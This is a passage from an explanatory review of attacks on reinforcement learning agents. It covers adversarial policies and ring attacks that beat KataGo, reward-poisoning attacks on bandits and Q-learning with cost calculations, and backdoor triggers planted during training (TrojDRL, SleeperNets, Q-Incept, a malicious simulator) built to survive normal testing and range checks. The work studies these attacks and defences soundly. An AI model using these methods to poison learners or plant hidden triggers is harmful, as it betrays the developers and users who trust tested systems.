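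$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \hat{\pi}(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

The first term is the average estimated value of the positions explored after move c. The second favours moves that the attacker's network scores highly, π̂(c), but that the search has rarely tried. N counts the positions explored from the current one, N(c) counts those explored after c, and α sets the weight on exploration.

This method predicts the victim's moves as if it did no search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A more exact version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search. The faster version was enough for the main results.

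The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would just have made it a better Go player. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, Wang and colleagues matched it against a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

### The passing trick and the ring

The first successful attack depended on how computer Go is scored. A game ends when both players pass. Under the rules in these experiments, an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. Human players would normally agree that these stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for most of the area it dominated.

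This attack beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Some people suspected that KataGo was only following human etiquette. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of these games.

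Even if one accepts that reply, the trick was fragile. With only 8 visits of search, KataGo lost 15% of games to the standard attack and 88% to a more exact version that needs more compute. With a simple rule against passing while it could still affect the result, KataGo beat the adversary in all 1,000 test games.

The second attack came from training against KataGo with this rule in place, and it relies on **a mistake about capturing stones**. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it, and an amateur would easily see this. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the entire ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

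The table gives the results of this "cyclic" attack on KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary can partly compensate by laying its trap further ahead. When an adversary had trained against deeper searches, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in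 all five.

The attack required substantial training, with about a million games and 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. However, a version trained with only 7.6% as much compute was already winning 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits.

The adversary is also bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary probably doesn't beat KataGo by being a stronger player.

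### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues had used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits. The copy's strength is uncertain, but the result makes it less likely that the vulnerability is peculiar to KataGo.

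People were better at using the attack against new programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on KGS, which had no connection to the researchers. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

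This changes who could realistically attack such a system. Finding the weakness took a lot of computing and a copy of the network to query, but once it was known, a skilled player could exploit it just by playing against the program. An attacker could likewise find a weakness in an open program and use it on a closed one.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, adding about half as much computing as the original training had used. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

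Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks, along with two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training a victim against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the new victim. In the second, they trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They did this because Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings.

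| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Won by the attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
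| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a final round of attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer had relatively little training, while the attacker's total includes all the training of the original adversary. The attacker's extra training against the transformer was less than the transformer's own training.

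The "gift" attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently so that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits. The separately trained attacker in the second-last row also weakens with deeper search, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder, and deep search gives some protection, but the 2024 ring attack still won more than half of its games at 65,536 visits.

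Defending against a known attack is easy. After Wu added positions from the two December attackers to KataGo's training, their win rates fell to 0% for the gift (at 512 visits) and 3% for the ring (at 4,096 visits). Finding new attacks takes much more computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the victims took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114. This slows defenders too, because they have to find each new attack before they can train against it. An attacker can also start from an old attack, and the one that beat the May 2024 network this way needed only 293 more GPU-days.

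The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to deal with one ring can deal with nearly all of them, but the networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on without learning how to handle rings in general. Convolution is not the sole cause, because the transformer failed too, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. They suspect self-play, in which an agent meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

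Pelrine could also beat the defended programs. He reproduced the larger ring against KataGo's December 2023 network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. An earlier form of the attack had taken him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. By then, KataGo's developer had begun releasing a larger and stronger series that Tseng and colleagues did not attack, so these results don't establish how KataGo fares today.

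### How much does one blind spot matter?

A Go player could reasonably consider these weaknesses unimportant, because a position that almost never arises in normal play is weak evidence of how well a program plays Go. KataGo was public from 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before they did.

That is right about average strength, but average strength doesn't limit how badly an agent can do against a particular opponent. Let w(o) be the victim's win rate against opponent o, and D(o) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Its average and worst results are

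$$\text{average} = \sum_o D(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst} = \min_o w(o)$$

If one game in 10,000 is against somebody who always wins with the ring, KataGo's average win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. Its rating would barely change, even though it would lose every game against this person. The average is the right measure for someone who studies openings with KataGo, but the wrong one if anyone could gain from making the program lose and can choose when to play it.

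A better objection is that Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so some sequence of moves must beat each of them. Tseng and colleagues answer it with a standard they call human robustness. Suppose an observer sees that a program is about to go wrong and hands the decision to a person of ordinary skill, without telling them what will happen. If that person would reliably and deliberately do much better, the program is not robust by this standard. All the Go programs in their experiments fail, because an amateur would avoid the losing blunders virtually every time. Losing to an opponent who calculates more deeply would not count as a failure.

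It is less clear whether the result extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust agent, since the programs are far better than people, an opponent's legal moves are limited, and playing well doesn't require a policy to leave itself open to exploitation. By this argument, if defences fail in Go, we shouldn't expect them to work more easily elsewhere. The two papers share several authors and one method of attack, although other players and programmers have independently confirmed the ring attack.

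Driving also differs from Go because the people on the road are not all trying to beat each other. Gleave and colleagues point out that in cooperative settings even the best policy may be exploitable. Anyone willing to step into the road can hold up a car that always stops for pedestrians, but nobody would want to train the car not to stop.

All of these attackers also needed a victim that stayed the same while they practised. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still looking for an exploit, so they have to keep starting again. But an agent that keeps learning from its opponents also gives them a chance to influence what it learns.

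## How can false rewards teach an agent the wrong behaviour?

An attacker who can falsify a learning agent's rewards can change which behaviour it learns to prefer, without altering its observations or playing against it. The effect is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and uses the rewards so far to choose the next option. The news recommender works similarly, except that it distinguishes between visitors.

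### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A bandit agent has to keep trying options that look poor, because a few unlucky payoffs may have given a good option a low average. UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, handles this by adding a bonus to each option's average. If the agent has picked option i a total of s times by round t, the option's score is

$$\text{average payoff of } i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}}$$

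and the agent picks the option with the highest score. The bonus shrinks each time the agent picks the option and grows slowly while the agent neglects it.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) shows how rarely this rule picks an inferior option. Suppose an option pays g less than the best one on average. Unless one of the recorded averages is off by more than its bonus, which is rare, the agent picks the inferior option only while twice that option's bonus is at least g. Over T rounds, this gives

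$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{s}} \ge g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{8\ln T}{g^2}$$

The rare errors add a small constant to this bound, 1 + π²/3, or about four picks.

The bound depends on the rewards the agent receives, which may differ from the options' true rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each pick and its reward, and can change the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker wants the agent to pick an inferior target option almost every time, and does this by leaving the target's rewards alone and making every other option look worse.

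### What the attack costs

Suppose a site chooses between two articles. Visitors click on the good one 90% of the time and on the attacker's target 50% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. The attacker deletes each click on the good article with probability 7/9. The good article's average reward then appears to be 0.2, and the attacker deletes an average of 0.7 clicks each time the site shows it. The target now looks better by g = 0.3, so g² is 0.09.

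| Rounds | Bound on showings of the good article | Bound on clicks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 819 | 573 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,228 | 860 |

These figures leave out the small constant, which adds about four showings and three deleted clicks.

The bound on the number of clicks the attacker deletes rises by only half when there are a hundred times as many rounds. Once the good article's average is low, the agent rarely shows it, so the attacker has few clicks to delete. The target article gets at least 91% of the first 10,000 showings and 99.8% of the first million.

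The numbers depend on the rule. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents a version with a slightly smaller bonus, whose bound has 6 in place of 8. With this version, the attacker would delete at most about 430 clicks in 10,000 rounds and 645 in a million.

An attacker can sometimes alter fewer clicks in total by lowering the good article's payoff further. Deleting every click on the good article removes an average of 0.9 clicks per showing, but widens the target's apparent lead to 0.5. UCB1 then shows the good article at most 295 times in 10,000 rounds, so the attacker deletes at most about 265 clicks. If the attacker lowered the payoff by less than 0.4, the good article would still look better. Adding fake clicks to the target would require many more changes, because the attacker would have to keep adding them every time the agent showed it. That would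 take roughly 4,000 clicks in 10,000 rounds and 400,000 in a million.

This calculation assumes that the attacker knows each option's average reward, but Jun and colleagues' main attack doesn't need that information. After the agent has tried every option once, the attacker keeps running averages of the true and falsified rewards. Each time the agent picks a non-target option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's falsified average below the target's average by a safety margin. Part of the margin is fixed by the attacker, and the rest allows for error in the target's average and shrinks as the agent picks the target more often.

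The attack was tested on a version of the rule with a slightly different bonus. In a simulation with two options and 10 million rounds, the attacked agent picked the inferior target in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it picked the target 156 times.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack that requires less total change to the rewards, growing roughly with the square root of ln T. Each time the agent returns to a non-target option, the attacker pushes that option's average reward down further, with a margin that grows by 10% per pick. The agent's bonus for that option then takes far longer to make up the difference. Zuo also proves that no attack on this rule can do much better.

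Zuo also analyses ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks at random. The attacker can't prevent the random picks and has to falsify their payoffs too, so the total amount of falsification grows with ln T. Zuo concludes that the upper-confidence-bound rule may be the easiest popular bandit algorithm to exploit. That comparison assumes the attacker can report arbitrarily low payoffs. With clicks, the lowest possible payoff is zero, so the most an attacker could do to lower the good article's average is delete every click.

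### Rewards over many steps

In a problem with many steps, a false reward can also change how the agent values the states that lead to it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied attacks on observations), attack Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values. After each step, the agent moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

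$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right)$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and δ is the attacker's change to the reward, which may be at most Δ in either direction.

If the attacker adds Δ at every step, the action values eventually rise by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1−γ). No attack within the limit can move a value further in the long run. The difference between two actions can therefore change by at most twice that amount, and an agent is safe in the long run if

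$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{the smallest gap between the best action and the next best}$$

The attacker can certainly succeed if Δ is greater than (1+γ)/2 times the largest gap they need to overcome.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five squares, with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the agent should always move right. The attacker wants it to run into the wall whenever it reaches the leftmost square. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent is safe if the limit on the attacker's changes to the reward is below 0.0069, and the attack is guaranteed to be possible if the limit is above 0.132. The theory doesn't establish whether the attack is possible between those values, though attacks with a limit of 0.1 worked in the experiments.

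The speed of an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker can react to the agent's progress. A fixed attack always makes the same change to the reward for a given state and action. With that change limited to 0.2, a fixed attack left the agent without the target behaviour for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. An attack that used the agent's current table, with a limit of 1, needed about 30 steps.

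Part of that difference comes from the larger limit, but fixed attacks improved only slightly when Zhang and colleagues gave them the same limit. A fixed attack has to wait for the agent to reach the right states by chance, and in the worst case this wait grows exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attacker instead uses rewards to steer the agent to a chosen state, teaches it the wrong action there, and moves on to the next. It starts with the most distant state and avoids undoing what it has already taught.

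The adaptive attacker needs both a large limit and access to the agent's table. At a limit of 0.1, reacting to the agent gave no advantage. Such an attack is also hard to discover automatically. An attacker that learned from scratch never taught the agent all the target actions in four tests, while one that started from the handwritten strategy did.

### Forcing a chosen policy without knowing the learner

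*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the environment but not the agent's learning algorithm. The attacker works out false rewards that make the attacker's target policy the best by a margin ε, then gives them to the agent. Any agent that learns well will then learn the target policy.

An agent "learns well" here if its regret, the reward it has missed by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Its average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. Under the false rewards, the agent loses reward each time it departs from the target policy, so it must do so less and less often.

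There are far too many policies to compare them all. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker need only compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state, of which there are 100. For action a in state s, it is enough to subtract

$$\chi(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\rho_{s,a} - \rho_\dagger + \epsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}\right)$$

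from the reward. Here ρ† is the target policy's average reward per step, and ρ with the subscript s,a is the average after switching to action a in state s. The denominator is the share of time the agent would spend in s after the switch. For example, suppose the switch would raise the average reward by 0.05, the attacker wants a margin of another 0.05, and the agent would be in s a quarter of the time. The attacker then subtracts 0.1/0.25, or 0.4.

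This attack leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged. In the experiments, changing those rewards too could make the largest change to any single reward much smaller, but it was a bad way to attack an agent that was still learning. The attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards indefinitely, even after the agent followed the target policy. When the attacker left the target actions' rewards alone, the average change it made to rewards per step fell towards zero.

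An attacker who can change rewards by any amount can always make the target policy best in this setting. Changing how one state follows another is less reliable. In a test with four states, this second kind of attack became impossible when the attacker wanted a margin above 0.85.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple attack for attackers who don't know the environment either. If the agent has a fixed list of actions, the attacker penalises it whenever it departs from the target policy and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. In experiments, agents gradually learned to choose actions close to the target ones. The argument that this is the best attack of its kind depends on an assumption about how the agent learns.

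### Which problems resist poisoning

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) answers the question of whether any linear Markov decision process is naturally hard to poison. In these processes, a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each state and action. The reward at stage h is a sum of the features with weights θₕ, written φ(s, a)·θₕ, and the next-state probabilities are also linear in the features. Actions that share features therefore have related rewards, so an attacker may be unable to make one action look worse without affecting another.

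For example, suppose a recommender describes each article by two features, how much of it is about football and how much is about cooking. The football article earns a reward of 0.9, the cooking article earns 0.1, and an article that is half of each earns their average, 0.5. The recommender is built on the assumption that rewards follow this linear pattern.

An attacker can easily promote the cooking article, which is the worst, by making the football article's reward appear to be 0. The mixed article's reward then appears to be 0.05, so cooking looks best at 0.1. But the attacker can't make the mixed article, which ranks in the middle, look strictly best, because its estimated reward is the average of the other two and can't be greater than both. A recommender that kept a separate average reward for each article would not have this protection.

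In general, the attacker looks for false reward weights θ† that leave the target actions' rewards unchanged but make those actions the best by as large a margin as possible:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{such that}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
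& \|\theta^\dagger_h\| \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditions apply at every stage and in every state that the target policy π† can reach. The top condition also applies to every action a other than the target action. The middle condition means that the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged when the agent takes the target action. The last condition limits the size of the false weights.

An attacker can poison the problem efficiently if and only if ε\* is greater than 0. "Efficiently" means that the agent follows the target policy in nearly every episode, while the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. When ε\* is greater than 0, the attack works on any agent whose regret also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. When ε\* is 0 or less, at least one standard learning algorithm, LSVI-UCB, can't be poisoned efficiently, even though it wasn't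 designed to resist attacks. If every state and action has its own feature, as in Q-learning's table, and the limit is on the size of each false reward, the condition reproduces Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The tasks aren't linear, so the researchers first trained a network to find features that made each one approximately linear. Because this training is random, the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 vulnerable versions and 100 robust ones, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

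| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attacker reached the goal | Predicted robust: attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The condition predicted the outcomes well, but it describes the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that it may not guarantee anything about the original task. A developer who found a task "robust" could lose that protection by retraining the features.

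Another attack works for someone who knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. The attacker first steers the agent towards the target policy and uses what happens to estimate the action values, then works out lasting penalties for other actions. Over T episodes, the total amount of tampering grows roughly as T to the power of 3/4. This rate holds only under several conditions, including that the agent uses a particular type of learning algorithm. If this method finds no attack, a different attack may still work.

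### Poisoning an agent whose weights don't change

False rewards can also mislead an agent with frozen weights if it uses a record of past rewards to choose actions. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of interactions. In a new task, it starts with an empty record and adds each action and reward.

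The main test used bandits with five options, whose average payoffs were drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the agent received a falsified reward at 40% of them. The attacker learned how much to add to or subtract from each option's payoff to lower the agent's true total. The budget was large, since an attacker who used it all on one option could shift that option's false payoffs by 3.

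To make the network more resistant, the researchers trained it further while 200 attackers, each on a different task, learned to mislead it. The network learned to predict the truly best option from the falsified record. The table shows regret over 500 steps, so lower is better. Picking at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Agent | No attack | Random false rewards | Attacker trained against this agent |
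|---|---|---|---|
| Network with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Network without it | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Corruption-robust version of that rule | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Adversarial training cut the regret under attack by more than half and did little harm to performance when there was no attack. However, the network seems to have learned about a particular kind of attacker. It did worse against random false rewards than against the attacker trained to defeat it. Under random false rewards, it also did worse than the corruption-robust rule.

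The network showed the same weakness against an attacker that could react to the agent's past behaviour. Its regret rose to about 88, no better than the corruption-robust rule's 85. A network trained against reactive attackers kept its regret to 37, but lost about 21 with no attack.

The defence also needs clean versions of the training tasks and a source of correct actions. When the researchers replaced a random 30% of the correct actions with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. A developer can meet these requirements in a simulated bandit, but would find it harder where nobody knows the best action.

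### What corruption-robust bandits guarantee

Researchers have also designed bandit algorithms with mathematical guarantees against false rewards. These guarantees can't cover every attacker, so they have to assume some limit on what the attacker can do. When the attacker deletes 7/9 of the clicks on the good article, the agent receives the same rewards as it would from an honest site where that article's average reward is 0.2. An algorithm that performs well on every honest site must therefore choose the wrong article here. Jun and colleagues prove that a fixed reduction in reward larger than the biggest true gap defeats any algorithm whose regret grows only with ln T, and that the attacker's total change to the rewards also grows with ln T.

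One approach limits the total corruption, C. Jun and colleagues write that an attacker against Lykouris and colleagues' randomised algorithm must prepare false payoffs for all the options before the agent picks one. The corruption in a round is the largest change prepared for any option, even one the agent doesn't pick. In the example, Jun and colleagues would count at most about 573 deleted clicks in 10,000 rounds, but under Lykouris and colleagues' definition the corruption is 0.7 in every round, or 7,000 in total. A guarantee against small amounts of corruption could therefore cover a short burst of fake clicks, but not this attack.

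Even under this restriction, the guarantee must weaken as C grows. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two articles pays 0.9 and which pays 0.5, and the attacker lowers the better one to 0.5 so that they look identical. This uses up 0.4 of the budget per round, so the attacker can keep it up for C/0.4 rounds. Until then the agent can only guess. If the better article is equally likely to be either one, the agent picks the worse one half the time and loses 0.4 each time it does. Its average loss is

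$$\frac{C}{0.4} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = \frac{C}{2}$$

No algorithm can avoid this loss, so the best possible guarantee weakens at least in proportion to the corruption, C. If C is a fixed share of all rounds, the loss also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Another approach limits the share of payoffs that are false. The corruption-robust rule in the table above discards some of the highest and lowest payoffs for each option before averaging the rest. This keeps a few extreme false payoffs from moving the average far, but some error remains. The median, or middle payoff, is an extreme version of the same idea. If an attacker makes a share of an option's payoffs very low, the median shifts to a lower point among the honest ones. For honest payoffs with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the experiment, the shift is as follows.

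| Share of payoffs that are false | Error in the median | Error in the ordinary average if each lie subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Over 50% | No limit | More than 1.5 |

More data doesn't remove this error. With five options spread at random between 0 and 1, the best two differ by 0.17 on average. At 40% corruption, even ranking by the median could often put them in the wrong order, which helps explain why the robust rule did only slightly better than the ordinary one.

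### When can an outsider set the rewards?

To mislead the agent with the smallest total change to its rewards, an attacker must see every choice the agent makes and be able to change the reward before the agent learns from it. Jun and colleagues identify two places in a large recommender system where this could happen. One is the step that matches each click to the article shown, and the other is the transfer of those records to the software that updates the policy. Both are inside the company's systems, so the attacker would have to be an insider or an intruder.

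An ordinary user controls only the rewards from their own visits. Suppose attackers make up a share q of the visitors in the two-article example. They never click on the good article and always click on the target, while everyone else behaves honestly. The target looks better only if

$$0.5(1-q) + q > 0.9(1-q)$$

which requires q to be above 2/7, or about 29% of all visits. They would also have to keep this up for as long as the agent went on learning, so the number of fake visits would grow with the site's traffic. The intruder, by contrast, would need to delete at most about 860 clicks in a million rounds.

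Outsiders have a better chance of misleading the agent when two options have similar rewards. If the articles' average rewards were 0.52 and 0.50, faking about 2% of visits would be enough. Outsiders may also have more influence over what a personalised recommender learns about small groups of readers, because a few fake accounts could supply much of the data about a rare type of visitor.

Other agents take rewards from people in less obvious ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that treats a user's tone as a reward, so someone could discourage it from using a harmless greeting by replying angrily. Companies also train language models on users' ratings, which raises the separate question of how much one person's rating affects the answers everyone else receives.

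Robots and game-playing agents usually get their rewards from code that the developer wrote, and outsiders can't change that code by using the finished product. The risk is greater if the developer trains the agent in someone else's simulator. The supplier can set every reward in the simulator, and could teach the agent a bad policy or plant a backdoor.

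## How are hidden triggers planted while a policy is being trained?

Someone who controls an agent's training can plant a backdoor that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The attacker uses the backdoor after the developer has tested and frozen the policy.

### Two goals, measured separately

The attacker wants the poisoned agent to take a target action when the trigger is present and perform normally otherwise. Researchers check for normal performance by comparing the agent's benign return, its average return without the trigger, with that of agents trained without poisoning. If the two are close, ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor.

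To measure the second goal, researchers add the trigger to many observations and count how often the agent takes the target action. A robot that can choose any speed will almost never match a target exactly, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as a success if every part of it is within 0.2 of the target.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) add a control requiring that a normally trained agent do equally well with or without the trigger. If it doesn't, the trigger may be exploiting a weakness that the agent would have had anyway.

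An attack with a low success rate can still do a lot of damage. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned agents on the Atari game Q\*bert. One took the target action only 33% of the time when it saw the trigger, but its score still fell by 75%.

### One poisoned step

Kiourti and colleagues' attack, TrojDRL, was to their knowledge the first to plant a hidden trigger in deep reinforcement learning agents. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds a 3-by-3-pixel patch to the corner of the latest game frame. The attacker then changes the reward to 1 if the agent responds with the target action, or to −1 if it does anything else. The agent learns from this step as it would from any other.

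The penalty is necessary because the training algorithm favours actions that do better than average. It computes an action's advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where V(s) is the average return from situation s under the current policy. Suppose the agent takes the target action in half of the triggered steps, and ignore later rewards. With rewards of 1 and −1, V is 0, so the target action has an advantage of 1 and the others have −1. If the attacker gave a reward of 1 for every action, V would also be 1 and no action would have an advantage.

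The agent also has to try the target action before it can learn to prefer it. An attacker who runs the training can override the agent's choices, forcing the target action in half of the poisoned steps and another action in the rest. An attacker who only supplies the environment has to wait for the agent to try the target action. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, to plant a trigger.

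Poisoning too early in training can ruin the agent. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned a simulated Hopper robot from the start of training. It soon learned the backdoor, but its normal performance stayed near zero. Their own attack starts only after a statistical test finds no further improvement in the agent's normal return. It then picks the part of the observation that most influences the policy and uses gradients to choose the trigger's value. On Hopper, this produced the target action 98% of the time, with a normal return close to that of a clean agent. The attacker must be able to track the agent's progress, which isn't necessary when poisoning from the start.

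### Adjusting the rewards after the episode

Fixed rewards don't work for every task. Suppose the agent gets +1 for taking the target action when it sees the trigger and −1 for doing anything else, but the target action ends the game, while ignoring the trigger lets the agent collect later rewards worth 5. Obeying earns 1 and disobeying earns −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. A larger bonus for obeying would fix this example, but a bonus can also make the agent prefer a slow route to a fast one, because the slow route gives it more chances to see the trigger and collect the bonus. This lowers the agent's normal return. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that for some tasks, no fixed bonus can both make the agent obey the trigger and preserve its normal return.

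TrojDRL's attacker has to set each reward before knowing what will happen next. The SleeperNets attacker instead waits until the episode is over, then edits the record before the agent learns from it. By then the later rewards are known, so the attacker can estimate the value of the next state, V(s′), and subtract it:

$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. When the learning algorithm evaluates the step, it adds the discounted value of the next state:

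$$r' + \gamma V(s') = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+]$$

The later rewards cancel out, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. The theory also includes a correction to the reward just before the trigger appears, so that reaching a triggered state is worth as much as reaching the same state without the trigger. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid triggers.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and otherwise performs the original task as well as possible. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values. In practice, the attacker has to estimate these values, and training may not find the best policy.

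The false rewards can also be easy to spot. If an agent could expect another 400 points and γ is 0.99, the attacker would have to record a reward of about −395 in a game that might normally award a few points at a time. A check on the range of rewards would catch this.

Q-Incept, a later attack by the same three researchers, keeps rewards within their normal range. The attacker finds steps that led to high returns, adds the trigger to the observations at those steps, and replaces the recorded actions with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action seems to have led to high returns. The attacker doesn't need extreme rewards but has to change the recorded actions as well.

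### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Many robotics simulators, including MuJoCo, only receive actions and return the resulting states, while the developer's code computes the rewards. A malicious simulator may therefore have no access to rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for this case.

In the Daze attack, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues from there. If the agent does something else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for the next few steps (eight in the Atari tests). Random actions usually lead to lower rewards, so the agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger, even though the rewards are all genuine.

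The guarantee is similar to that of SleeperNets, but it assumes that acting at random is never part of the best policy. This is true of most tasks that agents are trained for, since random actions usually lead to failure, as when a robot moves at random and falls over.

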